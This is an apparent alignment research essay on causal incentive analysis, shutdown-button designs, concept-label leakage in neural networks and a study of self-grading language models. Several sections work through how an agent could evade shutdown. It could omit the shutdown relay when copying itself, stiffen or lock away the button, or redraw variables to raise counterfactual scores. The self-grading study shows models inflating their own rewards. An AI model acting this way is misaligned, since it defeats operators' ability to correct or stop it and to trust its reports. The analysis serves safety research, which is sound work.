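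Redrawing makes stability harder to judge. With the original split, the agent pushes the person into the river only by accident, and designers might reasonably accept that risk. After the redrawing, her fall is still formally a side effect, because the agent gains nothing from her position. But it now happens every time the agent carries out its best plan, so evidence that accidental pushes are rare would not help designers estimate the risk from this agent.

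### Choosing the variables

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a causal graph with defined vertices, and that in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality". They add that designers must be able to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state consists of beliefs. They also note that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

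Everitt and colleagues had been somewhat more optimistic in *Agent Incentives*, arguing that many causal relationships follow directly from how engineers design an agent and its objective. That is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, which an engineer programs, but it doesn't help with arrows between latents in a learned model, such as the one from the person's position to the clear path.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Farquhar and Everitt worked on after their work on path-specific objectives, offers some rules for choosing variables. Each variable should represent something that matters, either in itself or as a means of influence. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on it. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping. Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another.

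The last rule would catch the redrawn path if "the way is clear" means that nobody is standing on it, because the person cannot be on the path while the path is empty. It would not catch a latent for "the agent can get past", because a person could step aside without leaving the path, which makes the two variables logically independent. If nobody in the data ever steps aside, the model can still have a direct arrow from barging to getting past, and the short way scores 10.

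In the comments on *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, a reader objected that something has to decide how to divide the world into variables before anyone can calculate a counterfactual. Everitt replied that the variables form a reference frame, and that each needs a well-defined operation for measuring it and another for setting it. Once these operations are defined, anyone who carries out the same experiment will get the same distribution of results.

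The reader answered with an example in which a sensor turns on the sprinklers only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube covered in a fine mix of red and blue paint. It looks violet to her, but the sensor doesn't detect it as violet, and the grass dies. Everitt agreed that the owner and the sensor were measuring different variables. He thought that careful testing is usually enough in practice, but that the problem could matter for a superintelligent system. He said that causal models don't solve the general problem of what terms refer to, and that natural language has the same difficulty.

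Kenton and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the diagram of the recommender scored on original opinions. For each variable, they add a node for the mechanism that determines how it depends on the others. If engineers train the click predictor on past users, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictor, and the recommender will adapt to the new predictor. The recommender's behaviour then depends on how posts influence people, although the original diagram shows no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues say this casts doubt on the graphical analysis of incentives and its applications, including the work on path-specific objectives. Their condition for trusting the analysis is that only the agent's decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

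A naming rule that learns from data the agent helps produce also seems to break this condition. In the office, for example, when the assistant's policy changes the records, it also changes the mechanism that computes the score. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case.

Two accurate descriptions of the same system can lead to different conclusions about incentives. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's objective is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately. If researchers apply the single-agent test to the actor or the critic, they find no incentive to control the environment's state. If they leave out the critic and describe the system as one agent pursuing reward, they do find this incentive, which matches what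 the system does in practice. Kenton and colleagues warn that the test was not designed for diagrams with two agents.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that the simpler description is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that under a suitable translation between their variables, matching interventions on the two models produce the same distribution of outcomes. Researchers can use this condition to check whether a coarser set of variables is faithful to a detailed model, but not whether the detailed model has the right variables. The check therefore could not by itself reject the direct arrow from barging to the clear path.

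The broader question of how to choose a frame also remains open. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that researchers could choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour, but they say it is unclear which principles are defensible. Prediction alone would not decide between the two models in the barging example, because both predict every observed outcome correctly.

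*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that does not require a delicate part of the state. The agent learns only from the immediate reward for an action and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, which removes the agent's incentive to control anything at later time steps.

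## A shutdown button set by intervention

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, describe an agent that plans as though an intervention will set the shutdown button, so it has no reason to influence the button. But the intervention protects only the latent variable that "button" refers to. "The button is pressed" should be easier to define than "the human's decision" or "users' preferences", because a button has only two settings, but "button" could still refer to several things, including the operator's request, the cap she pushes down and the signal that reaches the controller.

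They aim to overcome the barriers that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) met in *Corrigibility*. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, not manipulate the button, and build only helpers that behave the same way. An older method, utility indifference, compensates the agent for the reward it loses when told to shut down. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that such an agent has no reason to prepare for shutdown, so it may build helpers that ignore the button.

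### Two subagents and a bet

The agent contains two subagents. The working subagent has a utility function u₁ for the agent's ordinary task, and the shutdown subagent has a utility function u₂ for shutting down. Both must agree on every action, and if either vetoes it, the agent takes a default action instead. The agent acts once, the operator presses the button or leaves it alone, and the agent acts again. The subagents plan under different interventions:

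- The working subagent maximises E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

Suppose the agent runs a factory. Continuing to work is worth 10 to the working subagent and 0 to the shutdown subagent, shutting down is worth 0 and 10, and the default action is worth 4 to each. The working subagent offers a deal in which the agent shuts down if the button is pressed and works if it isn't. Each subagent acts as though the button is certain to end up in its favour, so each expects 10 from the deal and sees no loss in conceding the other outcome. They therefore bet all their influence on the button.

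The veto also applies to helpers. The shutdown subagent would veto a helper that kept the factory running whatever happened to the button, because that helper would be worth 0 to it and a veto would be worth 4.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that bets like this arise whenever one agent serves two parties with different beliefs. In its example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them and the whole cake is worth 30. A robot that always splits the cake gives each of them 20, but if it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

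They prove that a policy which cannot be improved for one party without harming the other must at each step maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂],

where w₁ and w₂ are starting weights, o is everything the agent has observed, and P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two parties gave to those observations. The party that predicted better gains influence. The formula carries over to the factory if we treat each subagent's intervention as its belief. It also shows that the bet depends on what the agent observes. The robot can see the cake, but a factory controller only receives a signal from the button.

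### Why neither subagent moves the button

The working subagent gains nothing by bribing the operator not to press the button, because it already plans as though nobody will press it. The shutdown subagent likewise has no reason to get her to press it. Carey and Everitt describe a single-agent version called causal indifference, which adds the expected utilities under the two interventions. They classify it as a kind of path-specific objective.

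An exchange in the comments on the proposal shows why the intervention is essential. A commenter imagined three equally likely scenarios. In the first the button is pressed, in the second it isn't, and both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the agent wins a lottery and gets control of the button, which is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. Suppose each subagent, instead of intervening, averages over the scenarios in which the button has its preferred setting. If they agree to press the button after winning, the working subagent expects 0 and the shutdown subagent expects (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If they agree not to press it, the working subagent expects (0 + 6)/2 = 3 and the shutdown subagent expects 0. Both therefore gain 3 by agreeing not to press it.

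Wentworth replied that this calculation uses ordinary conditional probabilities. An intervention sets the button in all three scenarios, including the one where the agent supposedly controls it. Under intervention, the subagents expect 2 and −2 whichever plan they follow, so neither gains from the agreement. The commenter accepted this. Wentworth also told A.H. that the interventions were the main thing missing from the version in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024).

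### What "pressed" has to match

Wentworth and Lorell leave several questions about meaning open. They ask how designers can make sure that the subagents agree on what a pressed button looks like, so that the bet is settled properly, and that their understanding matches the operator's. They also ask whether the intervention changes what the designers intend it to change, and whether all of this will stay stable as the subagents learn more.

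Somebody has to specify what the variable refers to in the world, as with the choice of road in the commute model. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) treats this as a separate step. In Wentworth and Lorell's design, this step has to be done twice for "pressed", once for the intervention and once for the observation that settles the bet.

### The signal to the controller

Another commenter objected that the subagents are certain about the button but not about the signal that relays its setting to the controller, so they might manipulate the signal. Wentworth answered that the subagents would change the signal only to make it more accurate. Each subagent acts as though the button will be set in its favour, so an error in the signal can only hurt that subagent.

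In the factory example, if the reading is wrong 5% of the time, each subagent expects 9.5. A perfect repair that takes 0.1 from each would raise that to 9.9, so both agree to it. If the working subagent proposed rigging the signal to read "unpressed" permanently, the shutdown subagent would expect 0 and veto the plan.

The commenter had also considered a version in which the intervention sets the signal instead of the button. When the agent copies itself to another machine, the subagents leave out the wiring from the button because they are convinced the signal will arrive anyway, so the real button has no effect on the copy. Wentworth said copying is acceptable as long as the copies respect the shutdown signal, but his argument about accuracy applies only when the intervention sets the button.

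A learned naming rule could turn the first version into the second. Suppose the rule picks the latent that best matches past records of "pressed", and the records come from the controller's own log. The signal matches every entry, while the position of the cap matches 95% of them, so "button" comes to refer to the signal. Suppose also that including a reliable relay in a copy costs each subagent 0.1. Without the relay, no signal ever arrives and the copy keeps working. When "button" means the cap, the shutdown subagent expects 9.9 with the relay and 0 without it, so it insists on the relay. When "button" means the signal, it expects 10 without the relay. Its gain splits into

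10 − 9.9 = (0 − 9.9) + (10 − 0) = −9.9 + 10.

The working subagent doesn't need the relay, since a missing signal counts as "unpressed". Redrawing the variable therefore removes the only veto that protected the relay, and each subagent gains 0.1. The comments don't include this calculation, but it follows from the commenter's two versions.

Naming the cap causes a similar problem one step earlier in the chain, because neither subagent then cares whether the operator can reach it. The commenter with the lottery example pointed out that both would lock the button in a vault full of sensors with no people inside, since people can cut wires or block the camera. As Wentworth's reply predicts, this would make the reading more accurate, but nobody could press the button. Wentworth also agreed that the shutdown subagent would not veto the button's removal. The hope is that the working subagent won't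 bother to remove a button it expects to stay unpressed.

Carey and Everitt's version intervenes on the human's request. The cap and the wire are both causally downstream of that request, so the agent has a reason to keep them working. But a request is harder to measure than a cap, and causal indifference still gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly before she decides.

### A half-pressed button

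Wentworth's reply also assumes that both subagents want an accurate reading of the same thing. Suppose the button's cap can travel 4 mm. In all the past data, the operator either left it alone or pushed it all the way down, so "the cap has moved" and "the cap is fully down" fit the records equally well. The working subagent's model uses "the cap is fully down" as its latent, and the shutdown subagent's model uses "the cap has moved". One day the operator pushes the cap down 2 mm and stops.

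The working subagent plans under do(fully down = no), which leaves room for a half-press, and it gives one a probability of 10%. The shutdown subagent plans under do(moved = yes) and gives a half-press a probability of 20%. Their expected utilities depend on which fact a perfectly reliable sensor reports:

| The sensor reports whether | Working subagent | Shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| the cap has moved | 9 | 10 |
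| the cap is fully down | 10 | 8 |

Each subagent wants an accurate reading, but of a different fact. Changing the sensor's definition gives 1 to the working subagent or 2 to the shutdown subagent, even though the operator does nothing differently. Both definitions beat the default's 4 for both subagents, so the veto doesn't decide between them and the subagents have to bargain.

By Critch and Russell's result, an efficient bargain maximises a weighted sum of the two columns. If w is the working subagent's weight, "fully down" wins when

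10w + 8(1 − w) > 9w + 10(1 − w),

which means when w is greater than 2/3. Wentworth and Lorell suggest giving most of the bargaining power to the working subagent, so that people can watch the system do its task. In this example, enough bargaining power for that purpose also decides that a half-press doesn't count. If the operator meant the half-press as an order to stop, the agent ignores her.

The mismatch can also bring back direct tampering. Suppose the sensor reports any movement, and the working subagent proposes a stiffer spring that rules out half-presses. This raises its expected utility from 9 to 9.8, after subtracting 0.2 for the spring. The shutdown subagent plans as though the cap will move however stiff the spring is, so it still expects 10 and has no reason to object. The operator may then be unable to move the cap at all. Neither subagent takes this into account, because the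 working subagent has ruled out full presses by intervention and the shutdown subagent has ruled out an unmoved cap.

Outsiders can exploit the same gap. One objection in the comments was that the agent treats the button as independent of the human pressing it, so it could lose money to anyone who knows the two are correlated. Such a bet needs its own definition of what settles it. If an outsider offers each subagent something worth 1 if the operator's hand stays off the button until noon, both subagents gain by keeping her out of the room, because neither intervention fixes where her hand is. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button, and they mention bets with outsiders as a reason.

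### Choosing one definition

The designers could make both subagents use the same variable, such as the depth of the cap. The interventions would then be do(depth = 0 mm) and do(depth = 4 mm). If the controller observes a depth of 2 mm, it has observed something to which both subagents assigned zero probability. Both terms in Critch and Russell's formula are then zero for every action, so their result allows the agent to do anything. The subagents would have had no reason to cover this case in a bargain made before the press.

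A third subagent could plan for a half-press. Wentworth and Lorell's extension to many time steps already works this way, with one subagent for each time T at which somebody might first press the button:

E[u₂ | do(button unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations].

The third subagent would need a utility function, so the designers would have to decide what the agent should do in response to a half-press. It is right to make that decision explicitly, but adding subagents doesn't scale well. One commenter warned that a richer set of instructions would require exponentially many subagents, and that even if each had only a small chance of vetoing, at least one veto would be almost certain.

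Another option is to define "pressed" by hardware, for instance as more than 3 volts at one of the controller's terminals. The circuit then determines whether a half-press counts, and neither subagent can dispute it. But this voltage is the signal itself, so intervening on it gives the subagents no reason to maintain the wire. The definition must also still apply after retraining, which requires some way to find the same voltage among the new model's latents.

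*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes the opposite approach and replaces the button with a "shutdown request", which the operator can make in other ways. In specified circumstances, the agent must not try to prevent such requests. A half-press counts if the operator meant it as a request. This is closer to what she wants, but it makes "shutdown request" harder to tie to a measurement.

The goals that Hudson constructs to accept updates have a similar gap. His definition uses a function that assigns 1 to a state if somebody has just sent an update through a designated channel and 0 otherwise, but it doesn't determine which value a half-pressed button gets. Hudson notes that his method does not strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without any loss to the agent, so he recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channel causes the agent at least a slight loss. An agent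 could read a half-press as 0 without disrupting the channel or incurring any loss.

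## Concept labels in trained neural networks

A redrawn variable can keep its label while its content changes. Researchers have measured such changes in neural networks whose internal nodes are named after concepts. Ordinary training can produce these changes without a planning agent.

### Networks that answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the input is a knee X-ray, the concepts include "bone spurs", and the answer is the severity of arthritis. A concept predictor gives each concept a score, usually between 0 and 1, and an answer predictor turns the scores into a severity grade.

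This design lets a doctor ask what the network would conclude if one concept were different. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical X-ray that shows both bone spurs and a narrow joint space, which the network grades as 2. Setting "bone spurs" to 0 leaves the grade at 2, but setting "narrow joint space" to 0 changes it to 1. The labels act as the naming rule because they determine which node the doctor sets.

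Engineers can train the two predictors in three ways:

- Independent: the answer predictor learns from the true concept labels.
- Sequential: the concept predictor learns first, and the answer predictor then learns from its scores.
- Joint: both learn together, minimising the error in the answer plus a weighted error in the concepts.

With joint training, errors in the answer also change the concept predictor. The office engineers did something similar when they trained "decision" partly for a high score. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found that all three versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks, so accuracy alone did not reveal any problem.

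### Scores that contain more than their concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck to a single concept. Using 36,369 knee X-rays, they trained a separate network on each of ten expert concepts. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from each concept's true value. The errors below are root mean square errors, so lower is better.

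| Source of the concept values | One concept at a time | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Using only the tenth concept, the jointly trained network predicted the grade with an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 when the concept's true value was used. The network must have been using other information from the X-ray. It also did almost as well with that one concept as with all ten, so the node labelled with the concept had in effect become an estimate of the grade, an effect researchers call leakage.

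Concept scores can carry unintended information even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither, so every true label was "no". They then froze the concept predictor and trained an answer predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only its two scores. Because the true labels were the same for every image, the expected accuracy was 50%, but the network reached 69%. The score for "four", for example, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and this distance partly indicates which other digit the image shows.

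Mahinpei and colleagues also made a toy dataset from three independent random numbers. The answer is "yes" if at least two of them are positive, but the network has concept labels only for the first two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A predictor given the true values of the two labeled concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. It can't distinguish "yes" from "no" when exactly one of the two numbers is positive, which happens in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases. A quarter of the pairs of one "yes" and one "no" case are therefore ties, each counting as half an error.

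A jointly trained network with two concept nodes reached 0.999. Each node's score also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers are independent. Adding a third, unlabelled node did not fix this, because training did not reliably put the missing concept there.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on any pattern that reduces its training error, whether or not its designers intended it. The network doesn't plan this, so leakage is an instance of the training pressure described in the office example. In leakage, though, the name stays on its node and what the node represents changes, whereas in the office example the name "decision" moved from one latent to another.

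### Setting a leaky concept to another value

A doctor who sets a concept to "yes" has to assign a number to its node. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that practitioners usually use the 95th percentile of the node's values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". This convention is reasonable if the node contains only the concept, but any other information in the node is overwritten too.

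Suppose, in an invented version of the toy dataset, that the score for "the first number is positive" also encodes the sign of the third number:

| | First number positive | First number not positive |
|---|---|---|
| Third number positive | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Third number not positive | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The score is above 0.5 exactly when the first number is positive, so the concept would measure as 100% accurate. The answer predictor can recover both signs from the score, and it gets the second number's sign from the other node, so its answers are also always right.

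The query "Would the answer be 'yes' if the first number were positive?" should return "yes" whenever the second or third number is positive, which happens in 75 of 100 cases on average. The intervention sets the node to 0.9, but the answer predictor then computes its output as if the third number were positive too, so it outputs "yes" in all 100 cases. If the query sets the first number to "not positive" instead, "yes" is correct in 25 cases, but the network never outputs it. The concept therefore appears to change the answer in every case, when it really changes it in only half.

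An agent that earned a point for each "yes" answer to the first query would gain 25 points from this leakage. Under the decomposition used for the office assistant, the whole gain comes from redrawing, because the cases are the same and the network still predicts every actual answer correctly.

Almudévar and colleagues propose penalising whatever part of a node's value the concept label cannot predict. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is the squared distance between the node's value and a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". In the example, this would draw the scores 0.9 and 0.7 together, and the query would correctly return "yes" 75% of the time on average. But the network would lose the third number's sign, so with only two concepts its best AUC would drop back to 0.875.

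Other training objectives also affect the answers to these queries. When Dominici and colleagues trained a concept model jointly with a generator of counterfactuals, the model relied on fewer concepts, and setting a concept had a larger effect on its predictions. That may be desirable in a tool for explaining predictions, but the answer to "what if there were no bone spurs?" then depends partly on what else the engineers trained the network to do.

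### Measuring leakage and defending it

Leakage is hard to notice from a network's predictions alone because it does not make them worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that has to predict whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Researchers can look for leakage by comparing a score with the true value of its concept. Using I for mutual information, concept-task leakage is

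I(score; answer) − I(true concept; answer).

In the invented example, knowing the sign of the first number provides 0.19 bits of information about the answer, while the leaky score provides 0.5 bits, so the leakage is 0.31 bits. A related measure, inter-concept leakage, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four kinds of concept model, based on one training run of each:

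| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores may be accurate, but they have little influence on the answer, so low leakage doesn't guarantee that setting a concept will have the right effect.

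A network can use concepts well even if they mean nothing. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers images that a network has converted into lists of d numbers, which a linear rule can separate by class. The paper proves that randomly chosen concepts almost always preserve this separation if there are enough of them, where enough is a large enough multiple of d. As a remedy, it proposes splitting the prediction into a tree of m smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Random concepts can then preserve the separation only if there are about m times as many.

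In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Labelled concepts rarely contain everything relevant to the answer, so a network without leakage has to be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the additional information is kept apart from the part of the network that an intervention changes.

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained networks to identify bird species from photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. One network also had 500 unlabelled nodes through which other information could reach the answer predictor. Its training added a penalty for wrong answers when all 22 concepts were set to their true values. It identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained network with little leakage. The two networks predicted the concepts about equally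 well.

The leaky network also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the independent one. On average, the two networks shared 4.31 of the five nodes with the largest weights for a species, while two independently trained networks that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the leaky network shared only 2.01 with the independent one, and several leaky designs hardly improved when they received correct concept values.

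In a further test, Espinosa Zarlenga sometimes set 22 nodes in an ordinary network to the true concept values while training the network to give correct answers, but never trained the nodes directly to predict concepts. After training, the nodes' own values predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. How people intervene on a node during training can therefore affect what it contains.

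These results refute the claim that leakage always spoils interventions, but the interventions tested set concepts to their true values. A counterfactual query usually sets a concept to a value it did not have. Suppose a photograph shows a bird with black wings, and the query sets "black wings" to "no". The 500 unlabelled nodes still come from the original photograph and may still indicate black wings. The extra training term never presents the network with this combination, so it does not determine how the network should respond. The weapons matchmaker's data had the same gap, since it included no players with both mace skills and their original rankings.

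Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can harm interventions when new data differ from the training data. This is a serious concern for an agent scored on counterfactuals, because the agent's own actions can change the data.

### Testing what a variable does inside a network

Most networks have no labelled concept nodes. Researchers who think a network follows a particular algorithm have to look for the algorithm's variables among the network's activations, the numbers its units compute. In causal abstraction, the algorithm counts as a higher-level description of the network if some map connects their variables so that matching interventions have matching effects.

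*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of binary inputs. In the algorithm proposed to explain the network, the variables B₁ and B₂ are 1 if the first and second pairs match, respectively, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Two of the network's hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair of inputs. Both units are 0 exactly when x₁ and x₂ match, so together they are a good candidate for B₁.

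The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies a variable's value from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 0). Only the second pair matches, so the output is 0.
2. Run it on (1, 1) and (0, 1), where the first pair matches, and record the values of the two hidden units.
3. Repeat the original run with the recorded values in those units. If they represent B₁, the output should change to 1, because both pairs now count as matching.

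The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues also show another way to divide the same circuit into variables. Let D₁ be 1 if the first pair matches, as before, and let D₂ be 1 if the two comparisons agree. The output copies D₂. Since B₂ can be calculated from D₁ and D₂, both descriptions contain the same information.

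Yet they give different answers to a counterfactual query. Suppose all four inputs are 0, so both pairs match and the output is 1. What would the output be if the first pair did not match? Setting B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1 gives an output of 0, but setting D₁ to 0 while keeping D₂ at 1 gives an output of 1. B₁ and D₁ have the same meaning and the same value for every input, but the answers differ because the variable held fixed is different. An agent scored on this output could gain a point by replacing B₂ with D₂ in its world model, even if the naming rule still correctly identified "the first pair matches".

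### When every algorithm fits

A variable in a network may be spread over many units. To find it, researchers apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They swap some of the resulting numbers between runs, then map the result back to activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test can always be passed. Any algorithm for a task can be matched to any neural network under five assumptions:

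- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Each layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network's units can be grouped in an order that fits the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and set the activations so that the network produces it. The map then performs the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network was doing. Jørgensen and colleagues' impossibility result supports a similar conclusion, that a model's users can make it pass every experiment if they have enough freedom to decide what counts as an intervention.

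Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. On a pair-matching task like the one above, they achieved an interchange accuracy of over 80% with a small network whose weights were still random. They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on a task in which a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, says that Kristi gave something away, and asks for the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has an inner variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy with random models of every size, even though none of these models could do the task.

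The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most powerful map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this favours linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

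They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing the map on new cases also helps. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the maps had low accuracy on the test sentences, a sign that they had memorised details of the training examples.

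Philosophers have argued that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system would count as carrying out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues discuss this older form of the problem and agree that weak restrictions on mappings can lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They think the best approach is through generalisation and prediction.

Such restrictions would stop a naming rule from attaching "the manager's decision" to an arbitrary pattern of activations, but they might not determine whether the label refers to her judgement or to the submitted form. Both could have simple linear representations that work on new cases, including days when the assistant sends no messages. The employer would still have to say which one it meant.

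### Language models that grade themselves

A score can also stop serving its purpose while every variable keeps its meaning. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, classifying film reviews and summarising news, under three conditions. In Control, an external measure of quality determined the reward. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's grade was the reward.

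For Selfgrade, the prediction is that if honest grades average at most r < 1, always awarding a 1 earns at least 1 − r more per answer than honest grading. On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so the models were overconfident even without an incentive, and control over the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. In Selfgrade, inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answers are clearer. The other model, Mistral-7B, still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, so gaming the reward did not always replace learning the task.

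In Selfgrade, the reward was always the number the model wrote down. The model learned to write a higher number, which is direct tampering, so no concept was redrawn during training. The researchers changed what counted as quality when they set up the conditions. If they had used the self-grades to score the summaries from Honest, the average score would have risen by 0.55 without any change in the summaries or the grades.

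The concept bottleneck experiments have the opposite limitation. A node's content changes while its label stays the same, but the network is a predictor that takes no actions and cannot choose its training data. Sutter and colleagues themselves chose the maps that attached the algorithm's variables to their networks' activations. None of these experiments shows an agent redrawing a variable to raise its score.

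To show this, an experiment would need an agent whose actions affect the data used to assign a concept label, and a reward computed by setting that concept to another value. Researchers would also have to record which latent had the label before and after the agent acted. A rise in the reward would not be enough, since ordinary retraining might have moved the label anyway. The evidence would be better if the agent gave up some reward to steer the data, as the office assistant gave up 50 points, but stopped when the researchers fixed the label in advance.

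## Counterfactuals tied to chance events and default policies

A half-pressed button is hard to handle because the agent's plans depend on what counts as a press. Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by tying the counterfactual to an event the agent can't steer, such as a coin toss recorded and sealed before the agent was switched on. They can also ask what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed policy. Both approaches reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate people, but neither prevents it from redrawing the variables if the query still contains terms that need a naming rule.

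### A sealed coin toss

Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, suggests choosing a random event X that the AI system cannot manipulate. X could be a well-defined chaotic process, or the result of a past process that somebody recorded but hasn't revealed. The designers arrange the world so that the change they care about happens only if X = 1, and define the counterfactual as X = 0. They can make X = 1 almost certain, as long as X = 0 remains possible.

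With a shutdown button, for example, the agent would shut down only if somebody pressed the button and X was 1. The designers want the agent to plan as though X were 0, in which case the button does nothing. They can achieve this by paying a constant c whenever X = 1 and the ordinary reward R otherwise. The expected score is then

P(X = 1)c + P(X = 0)E[R | X = 0].

The agent can't affect c or the probabilities, so the best policy maximises E[R | X = 0]. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves that such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes X = 1 is impossible.

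This design leaves less room for redrawing than the design with two subagents did, because each subagent needed a latent for "pressed". If X is 0, no kind of press has any effect, so the agent's plans don't depend on whether a half-press counts. If X is 1, the circuit determines whether a half-press counts, and the agent has no stake in the result. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to keep the button working.

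Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised two objections in the comments on Armstrong's post. One is that an agent can form strange beliefs if it assumes something extremely unlikely. Suppose X = 0 has a probability of one in a million, and the agent gives a probability of one in 10,000 to the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation where X is always 0. Once it assumes X = 0, the probability of the simulation becomes about

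0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001) ≈ 99%,

so the agent plans for life in a simulation. If X = 0 had a probability of 1%, the result would be only about 1%. Christiano concludes that there is a lower limit on how unlikely X = 0 can safely be.

He also objects that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on what people would do in a situation they almost never encounter. If a button that works 99.9999% of the time fails, the operators will probably panic and turn the machine off some other way. An agent planning for X = 0 would expect this, so it would have a reason to stop them from pressing the button, and the design was meant to avoid giving it such a reason. Christiano is less concerned about conditioning on events that are reasonably likely.

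Nate Soares objected that the proposal amounts to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is always right when X = 1 but not necessarily when X = 0. An agent that assumes X = 0 treats the contents of the closed box as independent of its choice, so it takes both boxes. Since X is nearly always 1, the agent usually gets $1,000 when it could have had $1 million.

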